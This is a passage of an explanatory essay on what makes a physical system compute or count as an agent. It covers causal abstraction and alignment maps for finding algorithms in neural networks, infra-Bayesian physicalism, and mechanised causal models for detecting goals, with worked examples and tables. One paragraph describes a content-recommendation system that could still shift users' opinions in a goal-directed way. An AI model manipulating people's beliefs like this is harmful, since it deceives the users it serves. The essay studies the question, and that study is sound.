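Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some automaton, even if only one with a single state. On his account, a rock and a laptop therefore compute in the same sense and differ only in what they compute. Others want a definition of computation that excludes rocks.

On the *mechanistic* account, which Piccinini helped to develop, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing signals according to rules. These rules depend on differences between the signals, not on the material that carries them. A rock's parts have no such function. The account also explains how a computer can make a mistake. If a faulty calculator answers "6" to 2 + 3, it has failed to perform its function, whereas on a purely causal account it has only computed something other than addition. But the mechanistic account implies that two physically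 identical devices could differ in whether they compute, if one was built to compute and the other formed by accident.

On the *semantic* account, computation requires representation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends a version on which laptops and nervous systems compute partly because some of their physical quantities represent things, while rocks, stomachs and hurricanes do not compute. This account could settle which reading of the three-level gate is correct, if there is a fact about what the gate's voltages represent. One objection is that the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to assume that symbols stand for anything.

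A third approach, associated with Horsman and others, requires a user who encodes a problem in the system's starting state and decodes the answer from its final state. This suits the billiard balls, which a designer sets up and someone reads, but it suits brains less well. Sprevak points out that cognitive science aims to explain minds through the computations brains carry out, which would be circular if something counted as a computation only because a mind used or interpreted it. The mechanistic account avoids this circularity only if the functions of a brain's parts do not depend on anyone's purposes. Biologists already ascribe such functions to hearts and stomachs.

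## Matching an algorithm to a neural network by interventions

Researchers face a practical version of Putnam's problem when they ask which algorithm a trained artificial neural network carries out. Several matchings between algorithm and network may seem to fit. But researchers can test a proposed matching far more thoroughly than anyone could with a rock or a brain, because they can read and overwrite every number inside the network while it runs.

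These numbers are the network's *neurons*. They are arranged in layers, and a fixed formula calculates each neuron from the layer before it, so the neurons and their formulas already form a structural causal model. This model may have millions of variables, whereas the algorithm has only a few. Geiger and colleagues relate the two through *causal abstraction*, which requires that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

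L is the detailed model (here, the network), H is the simpler one (the algorithm), and Lᵢ is L after an intervention i. "Run" gives the values of all the variables when a model runs. The function ω turns an intervention on L into one on H, and τ turns a state of L into a state of H. One can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and run the algorithm under it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods give the same state of H for every permitted intervention, including doing nothing.

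### A small network that implements the XNOR circuit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 13 variables that does the same job as the XNOR circuit. It uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The inputs X1 to X4 are each 0 or 1, and the first hidden layer has four neurons:

H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)

H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3).

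Let p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4. Each sum is 0 if its pair of inputs agrees and 1 if it differs. The four neurons of the second hidden layer calculate ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times the others:

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The inputs correspond to A1 through A4. B1 is 1 if H1 and H2 are equal, B2 is 1 if H3 and H4 are equal, and C is 1 if Y is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. The table compares the two routes.

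| Inputs | Change to the network | Y | C, translated from Y | Matching change to the circuit | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | None | 0.01 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Set H3 and H4 to 0 | 0 | 1 | Set B2 to 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | None | 0.01 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | Set H3 to 0 and H4 to 1 | 0 | 1 | Set B2 to 0 | 1 |

The match holds only for a limited range of interventions. If someone set H4 to 200 in the last row, q would be 200 and Y would be 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01. C would then translate to 0, although the circuit gives 1. The definition doesn't cover this case, because it includes only values that arise from some actual input, and the network never produces a value like 200. Researchers usually obtain values that the definition covers by running the network on a second input and copying part of its activity into the first run, which is called an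 *interchange intervention*.

### Redrawing the variables before matching them

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm this neatly. Psychologists use a version of the XNOR problem, called hierarchical equality, to test for abstract thought. They show someone two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans, chimpanzees and neural networks can all learn to do this. When Geiger and others looked for the XNOR circuit inside a trained network, they found no separate groups of neurons that behaved like B1 and B2. They did find a match after *rotating* a layer, which means replacing the neurons' values with weighted sums of them. For two neurons u and v, the new variables might be proportional to u + v and u − v. The rotation loses no information, because the new variables determine u and v.

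Geiger and colleagues call any reversible recoding of this kind a *translation*. By their definition, a system implements an algorithm if some translation from a permitted class turns the system into a model whose variables can be grouped to give the algorithm as a causal abstraction. The definition doesn't specify the class, which might include only rotations or every reversible function.

This choice can decide whether a system implements an algorithm. A second circuit, for example, has the same four inputs. One gate, D1, compares A1 with A2. Another, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D2. No part of this circuit compares A3 with A4. But XNOR(D1, D2) always equals XNOR(A3, A4), so we can recover the original circuit by defining B1 as D1 and B2 as XNOR(D1, D2).

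Setting B1 to 1 in the original circuit should not change B2. The equivalent intervention in the second circuit requires both fixing D1 at 1 and rebuilding D2 so that it compares only A3 with A4. If the permitted class includes this translation, the second circuit implements the first. Many people would deny that it does, and Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own region of the system would support their view.

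### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

An *alignment map* is the translation that researchers use to look for an algorithm's variables in a network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map will do, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five conditions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
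- Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already gives the correct answer to every input.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. In outline, it works like this:

1. Since different inputs produce different activity, each layer still contains all the information about the input.
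2. The map describes a layer's activity with new coordinates. It chooses them so that each coordinate, which is a single number, differs for every pattern of activity. One coordinate is then enough to identify the input and work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.
3. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its coordinate with the value from a run on another input. The network would normally never produce the resulting combination by itself. But the combination still shows what the algorithm would answer after the same intervention.
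4. The map has to turn this combination back into activity in the network, and so far nothing determines which activity. The proof picks a pattern that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused patterns to do this for every combination.

The map therefore has to contain the algorithm's answer to every possible intervention. Similarly, with Chalmers's input recorder, whoever assigned the labels did the counting.

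The theorem requires the network to solve the task. If nobody intervenes, the map turns the activity into coordinates and back, which changes nothing, so the network's own output has to match the algorithm's. In experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues also found close matches for networks that could not do the task.

### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained their alignment maps with an existing method, distributed alignment search. The method runs a network on two inputs, uses the map to swap the coordinates that represent a chosen variable between the runs, and then completes the runs. It adjusts the map until the network's outputs match those of the algorithm after the same swap. The score is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of new test cases in which the outputs match.

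| | Hierarchical equality | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Say whether two pairs are alike in being "same" or "different" | After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, predict "Juana" |
| Network | Three hidden layers of 16 neurons | Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters |
| Main algorithm | Compare the items in each pair, then compare the results | Record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name |
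| Best accuracy in networks with random, untrained settings | Over 80% | 100% |

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map for the equality task. The first could only select individual neurons, the second could rotate a layer, and the third was a reversible neural network. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of a trained network. Rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Whether the two comparisons seem harder to find in later layers therefore depends on the kind of map.

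All three maps failed for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item and works out everything else at the end. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, about the level of guessing. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two that produced the same activity. The activity therefore probably contained the information needed, and the map was too small to use it in the way the theorem describes.

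Sutter and colleagues also tested language models of four sizes. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to predict the right name. Yet the researchers could match the algorithm perfectly to all four, even before training, when the parameters were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map was close to 100% accurate from the start.

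In the equality experiments, this is possible because every test case included an intervention. The score never counted the answers a random network gives without one, so the map could learn to produce correct answers. These matches are therefore not complete causal abstractions, which must also hold without interventions. The same is true of matches with the language models that failed at the task, whatever their score under interventions.

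Other results suggest that simpler maps are more informative. The reversible network did badly when the people in the test sentences had names that were absent from its training data. For the largest language model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the inference formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

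### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. Interventionists think an explanation should show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. An elaborate map does this for any question about the algorithm's variables, and it lets people change one variable while leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network does implement the algorithm, but that this fact may explain very little. They compare the theorem to results showing that capable agents must contain models of their world, which also put no limit on how the model corresponds to the agent's inner states.

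Geiger and colleagues think the elaborate map lacks a way to predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child does the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows. That prediction works only if arrows feed into the same inner comparison as faces do, and a map built from a list of known cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with rotations helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. They also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training.

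The reply is consistent with the failure on new names, but that failure also weakens the claim about control. The theorem's map would give control for every input, but constructing it would require complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. The maps that people can train may give control only for inputs similar to the ones used in training.

Causal abstraction alone also does not determine whether a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as the same and so gives a wrong answer. Saying that it *misrepresents* the shapes assumes that it is running the XNOR algorithm imperfectly. But another algorithm, with this one error built in, matches the network exactly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. Calling the answer a mistake therefore requires preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger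 and colleagues suggest two good reasons for this preference, though neither follows from causal abstraction. The simpler algorithm may predict more, or the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it.

### Whether neurons are natural variables

The maps could be restricted to the network's own neurons, which nobody has to choose because they are the quantities the network calculates. But the equality experiments are evidence against this restriction, since maps that could only select neurons generally did worst. Other research has found information spread over several neurons in more complicated patterns. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

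Sutter and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, though they regard it as indirect. Andrej Karpathy found in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information, and other studies found extreme values in particular neurons.

Even a neuron that carries meaningful information need not correspond to a whole variable in an algorithm. In the small XNOR network, H4 detects when X4 is larger than X3. Setting H4 to 0 changes B2 from 0 to 1 if X4 was larger, but has no effect on B2 if X3 was larger. Only H3 and H4 together can correspond to B2. So even if every neuron is easy to understand, finding an algorithm still involves deciding which neurons to group together.

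### Deriving the computations from a theory of the world

With an alignment map, someone proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in a system. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* instead starts from a hypothesis about the physical world and derives which programs that world runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in late 2021, and Kosoy explains it in the AXRP podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it as a mathematical version of the view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe.

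Roughly, the world runs a program if physical facts depend on the program's output. A calculator counts as adding 17 and 25 because its display would be different if the sum were different. The sum could not be different, so nobody can test this by an intervention. Kosoy and Appel instead consider an agent that has not yet worked out the sum. The agent leaves all the possible answers open rather than assigning probabilities to them. Its beliefs are "infra-Bayesian", which means that they consist of a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. With ordinary probabilities, the theory would imply that almost every program is always running.

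A *computational universe* is a complete list of outputs, one for each program. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, there are four computational universes. A hypothesis is a joint belief about which computational universe is the real one and what state the physical world is in. The *bridge transform* works out what the hypothesis implies about running programs:

1. Take a case allowed by the hypothesis, with a computational universe y and a physical state x. Add a set α of computational universes that includes y. The set is a guess at which computational universes the physical facts leave open.
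2. Do this for all the cases, with their probabilities. Then choose any rule for changing programs' outputs, such as "if program 1 outputs 0, make it 1". Apply the rule to y in every case, without changing x or α.
3. Discard the cases in which the changed universe is no longer in α. Check whether the hypothesis still allows what remains.
4. Keep the guess only if it passes this check for every possible rule. If all the universes in α agree about a program's output, the physical facts reveal that output, and the program counts as running.

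Suppose there is one lamp and one program that outputs 0 or 1. The hypothesis gives the probability that the lamp is lit for each output, but does not specify which output the program produces.

| Chance that the lamp is lit if the output is 1 | Chance that it is lit if the output is 0 | Highest possible probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 30% |
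| 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the first row, the lamp always shows the output, so the program must be running. In the second, the lamp is lit at least 20% of the time and dark at least 10% of the time, whatever the output, so a process unrelated to the program could account for these shares, which total 30%. In the third row, the lamp gives no information about the output.

This method needs no labels for physical states, but the hypothesis now partly takes their place. Suppose the program's output is in fact 1. A lamp that displays the output and a lamp that is always lit will behave identically, but only the first depends on the program. A hypothesis with the first lamp and a hypothesis with the second therefore predict the same events, even though they imply different computations. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving simpler hypotheses more weight. This may often favour the sensible answer, but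 the computations still depend on the choice of hypothesis, much as they depended on the choice of alignment map before.

### Why the agent could not object to a computation

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it is not. Even in the third row of the table, the program may be running undetected. For example, a program might be detectable from the positions of a gas's molecules but not from the gas's pressure and temperature. Kosoy and Appel wanted more detailed descriptions of the world to narrow down earlier conclusions without contradicting them, so their theory never rules out further computations.

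Because of this, an agent in their theory can act on a wish for a computation to run, but not on a wish for it not to run. The agent tries to minimise its *loss*, a number that measures how bad an outcome is and that depends on which computations run. Suppose it has a loss of 5 unless program Q runs. It can be sure of avoiding that loss by starting Q. But suppose it has a loss of 10 if program P runs. It can never rule out that P is already running, and it judges by the worst case. It therefore expects a loss of 10 whether or not it starts P, so it has no reason to avoid starting it.

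The resulting rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, is that running more computations can never make things worse if the programs' outputs stay the same. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse, however miserable that copy's life. Most people can imagine lives or worlds worse than nothing, so the principle seems to rule out ordinary human preferences.

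Kosoy and Appel considered whether the principle holds for ideal physicalist agents and humans are not such agents, or whether people should simply accept it. They also considered a simple mathematical fix, which is to assume that no computation runs unless the physical facts require it. But a more detailed description could then overturn earlier conclusions, which they expected to interfere with learning. Ogren regards the principle as the biggest limitation of the original theory and presents new definitions that remove it, so that an agent can also count the running of a computation as a loss.

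## What causal pattern makes a system an agent

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with an agent that has a loss to minimise. With a real animal or machine, we first have to find out whether it is pursuing anything. Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

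### Mechanisms that respond to one another

The mouse on the ice makes a choice D, lands on a side X and gets an outcome U, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues suppose that it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is therefore

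0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse this.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, the ice is so bad that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, so it does best by aiming away from the cheese.

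An ordinary structural causal model (SCM) cannot represent this kind of adjustment, because it assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. A *mechanised SCM* drops that assumption. It gives each ordinary variable, called an *object-level* variable, a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its direct causes. In the example, the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for X is the iciness of the floor, and the mechanism for U is where the cheese usually is. Mechanisms can have arrows between them, and here the arrows run from the mechanisms for X and U to the policy. These arrows run against the order of events, because the mouse chooses before it lands, but the rule for landing affects the rule for choosing.

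The model allows two kinds of intervention. An *object-level intervention* sets a variable without changing its mechanism. If an experimenter takes the cheese away in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse's policy stays the same. A *mechanism intervention* changes the mechanism, for example by putting the cheese on the left in most rounds from the start. The mouse can learn about this change and adopt a different policy.

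### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for discovering the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The algorithm finds that the policy responds to both the ice and the cheese.

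The mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake and about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanism of V still responds after someone has stopped W from affecting anything further.
2. The mechanism of V no longer responds after someone has stopped V from affecting anything further.

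The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal because U has no further effects in the model to cut off. If the mouse landed on a random side whatever it chose, it would have no reason to base its choice on the location of the cheese. The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adjusting its choice to the ice if it had the same chance of getting cheese wherever it landed.

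A second algorithm labels the variables. A variable is a *decision* if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism. It is a *utility*, something an agent pursues for its own sake, if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is the decision, U is the utility, and X is neither.

The mechanism arrows can reveal influences that an ordinary diagram leaves out. Earlier researchers had proposed scoring a content-recommendation system on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if its developers fitted the model to past users' clicks, the predictions would partly reflect how recommended content had changed those users' minds. If people started to react differently to the content, the predictions would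 change, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system could still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

They also prove that the algorithms correctly identify every decision and utility, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy available, stick to a fixed preference between equally good policies, and be able to learn about every mechanism intervention. A real mouse might fail the second condition if it kept heading for the side where it usually sees cheese even after its choice had stopped making any difference. The proof also assumes that terminal arrows run only into the mechanisms of decisions, so it doesn't show that only an agent could pass the test.

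The algorithms can misidentify even ideal agents. If a robot and a human share a single utility, the algorithms merge them into one agent. They can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and rocks

A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room by a fixed rule. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so by the definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

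| System | Change in what its output does | Does the system adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | The cheese is now usually on the left | Yes, if it can learn | Yes |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Policy frozen after training | Its actions now have other effects | Usually not | Yes, through retraining |
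| Rock in a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | Not if it got there by accident |

The frozen policy comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Once its developers stop the training, the policy generally can't adjust to a new environment, although training could have produced a different policy.

Whether a system adapts may depend on how long one waits. In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person can respond to cold immediately by dressing more warmly, whereas a species might need many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They also note that people can teach a language model things in its prompt. A model with frozen parameters might therefore change its behaviour as soon as someone tells it that a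 tool now works differently. So freezing a policy's parameters prevents adaptation only if information about the change can't reach it another way.

### Why a settling gas does not pass the test

The informal definition seems to fit a gas under a piston. The gas's "action" would be its pressure, because pressure can affect the piston's height, and its "policy" would be how the settled pressure depends on temperature. For one mole of gas, this policy depends on what holds the piston.

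| Piston | Settled pressure at 300 K | Settled pressure at 600 K |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move under a weight | 100 kPa | 100 kPa |
| Pinned at 24.9 litres | 100 kPa | 200 kPa |
| Pinned at 12.5 litres | 200 kPa | 400 kPa |

Inserting a pin at 24.9 litres changes how the pressure affects the piston and also changes the gas's policy, so there is an arrow from the piston's mechanism to the pressure's mechanism. This arrow meets the first condition for being terminal, because the gas's policy would still change in response to the pin even if the piston's height affected nothing else.

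The arrow fails the second condition. When the piston is pinned, the pressure has no effect on the piston's height, so an agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. Yet moving the pin from 24.9 to 12.5 litres still doubles the pressure at both temperatures. Unlike the ideal mouse, which responds to the difference its choice makes, the gas responds to the piston's position. The simplest form of Milburn and colleagues' particle-emitting machine fails for the same reason, since it would emit fewer high-energy particles even if no particle of either kind ever came back.

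If the model follows the gas through time, the gas doesn't seem to adapt. Its pressure is always nRT/V, and the piston changes only the value of V. The rule stays the same, just as the thermostat's rule does when the room gets colder.

The gas therefore fails the test because of how it responds, not because of what it is made of. A computer built from colliding balls could in principle run a learning program, and the balls, mirrors and program together might then pass. The gas's failure in this one model also doesn't rule out another choice of variables under which an ordinary gas would count as an agent.

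### Other definitions of agency

Some definitions of an agent need no experiments on what a system would do. According to Kenton and colleagues, Laurent Orseau and others (2018) count a system as an agent if a goal helps to *compress* its behaviour, or describe it more briefly. For example, describing thousands of chess moves as the result of trying to win might take less space than listing them. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system's only behaviour is a single choice between left and right, the description is already too short for a goal to compress. They also object that the definition may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the definition is based only on what a system actually does.

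Alex Flint (2020) describes an *optimising system* as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This seems to include the gas under a weighted piston, since the piston eventually returns to the same height after someone pushes it down. A gas spreading through a cylinder is harder to classify. It moves towards a single macrostate made up of an enormous number of microstates, so whether the target is "small" depends on which of the two we count. Kenton and colleagues find the proposal insightful but object that it doesn't separate the agent in such a system from its environment.

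A numerical measure comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible level of success at getting cheese, find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
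2. Choose the one that best predicts the actual mouse. Here it also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50.
3. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system that cannot affect an outcome always scores 0 for goals about that outcome.

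The measure can be applied without labelling any variable as a mechanism, and it comes in degrees. But it depends on which situations the model includes. Suppose a rock could have had any of ten sizes and only one would block the pipe. In a model with that one pipe, a rock of the right size gets the maximum score of ln 10. If the model includes ten equally likely pipe widths that each need a different size, the same rock fits only a tenth of the time and scores 0. A frozen policy that reliably finds the cheese scores as highly as a mouse that could relearn, so the measure separates pursuing a goal from adapting to new conditions.

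Some physicists use the word "agent" more broadly. *Agency in Physics* (2020) calls a system an agent when a given account leaves out its physical links. If a description of a gas ignores what led a person to compress it, the person is the agent. This explains why people can describe an experimenter's choices as free, but wind that compressed the gas could count as an agent too. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) is narrower, requiring a system to build a model and use it to guide its next interactions with its environment. A settling gas doesn't seem to do this.

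### Whether agency depends on a choice of description

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid relying on someone's choices. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Each of these requires a prior decision:

- Someone has to decide where the system ends. A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it.
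- Whether an action comes from the system depends on which causal variables the model includes.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A policy that maps each situation to an action could count as adaptive, because its output changes with the situation, or as fixed, because the map never changes.

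Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame*. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they have no mathematical definition of a frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. The objection seems too strong, because once someone has chosen the variables and the timescale, experiments can still show whether the policy responds to its consequences. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, and if it is, two people could both be right when they disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

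Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. Their example is a model of a thermometer, with variables for its blueprint, the finished instrument and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, instrument, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Instrument, correctness | Instrument | Correctness |
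| Blueprint, instrument | Blueprint | Instrument |

All three descriptions are reasonable. Someone designed the blueprint to get a certain instrument, and wanted that instrument because it would give correct readings.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In *actor-critic* learning, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model has two agents, since the critic aims for accurate estimates and the actor aims for actions that the critic rates highly. A model with fewer variables has a single agent that pursues reward.

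### Who separates the mechanisms from the other variables

The researcher Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in the comments on a post by Kenton and colleagues presenting their work. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables, but a physical system doesn't come divided this way. To apply the definition to an animal, we have to know what counts as its policy and which causes of that policy represent the effects of its actions. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers.

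Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repetition supplies a natural division. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. The steps are:

1. Draw the choice and the reward for two rounds, with a mechanism for each.
2. Add arrows from the first round's choice and reward to the gambler's policy in the second round, because the gambler learns from them.
3. Leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph. The effect of the machine's payout rule on the later policy now appears as a direct arrow between mechanisms.
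4. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Intervening on a merged mechanism changes it in both rounds, and observing it means observing the second round.

Events within a round are then object-level, and the rules that hold across rounds are mechanisms. This distinction works well for the mouse, since an experimenter can put it back in the middle square after each trial. It is less clear how it applies to a wild animal, whose life is not divided into rounds.

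Repetition also doesn't settle whether the gambler's memory is part of the policy. If it is, the policy changes from round to round. But the memory could instead be an input to a larger, fixed rule that assigns a choice to every possible history of wins and losses. The gambler then never changes policy, much as the gas follows one law whatever the piston does. So Everitt's procedure helps someone who has already decided to treat memory as part of the policy, but it doesn't show that this is the only correct description.

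Everitt agrees that reflexes are borderline. A reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he compares it to the thermostat, which gets its agency from its designers. He suggests reserving "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without being evolved, designed or trained again. Kenton expects that simplifying a model would usually not change whether it contains any agents, even if it changed their number, but says he has no results on this.

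### What a capable agent must contain

If agents respond to the effects of their actions, they may need some kind of model of those effects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the good regulator theorem (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state. This falls short of what the theorem was supposed to show, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

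*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result about an agent's *regret*, the difference between its average result and the best possible one. If an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough range of interventions on its environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent wins a prize for correctly guessing whether the grass will be wet. A gardener announces that she will turn on the sprinkler with probability r, and otherwise cover the grass so that it stays dry. If the sprinkler wets the grass with probability a, the grass will be wet with probability r × a, and the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when r × a reaches one half. If the agent switches at r = 62.5%, then a must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. Repeating this with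 other combinations of interventions recovers the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the prize.

If the agent is imperfect, the recovered model may lack some weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments. For example, a variable might affect how much an outcome varies but not its average, and an agent that maximises its average result could ignore that variable.

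The main limit of the 2024 theorem is that the agent must do well under all mixtures of certain simple interventions on every variable, including variables it can't observe, although it may know which intervention has taken place. The proof also covers only tasks like the guessing game, where the agent's decision does not affect the environment. It doesn't cover the mouse, whose choice affects where it lands. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

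Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They prove that its policy determines the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For example, suppose the mouse returns to the middle square after each trial and has to choose right 20 times. Before the trials, it makes a move that commits it to landing on the right either at most r times or more than r times. If it lands on its chosen side 75% of the time, the better goal is "more than 14" when r is 14 (a 62% chance of success) and "at most 15" when r is 15 (59%). The value of r at which the mouse switches goals therefore shows that it lands on the right about 15 times in 20.

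For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But the behavior of an agent that optimizes only for the next step gives no information about these probabilities, because it can choose the best action without representing how likely that action is to work.

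Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents completely failed at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose two features of the environment always change together from one step to the next. To plan in that environment, an agent needs to know how likely each combination is, but not which feature causes the other. It does need to know this if someone might intervene on one of them.

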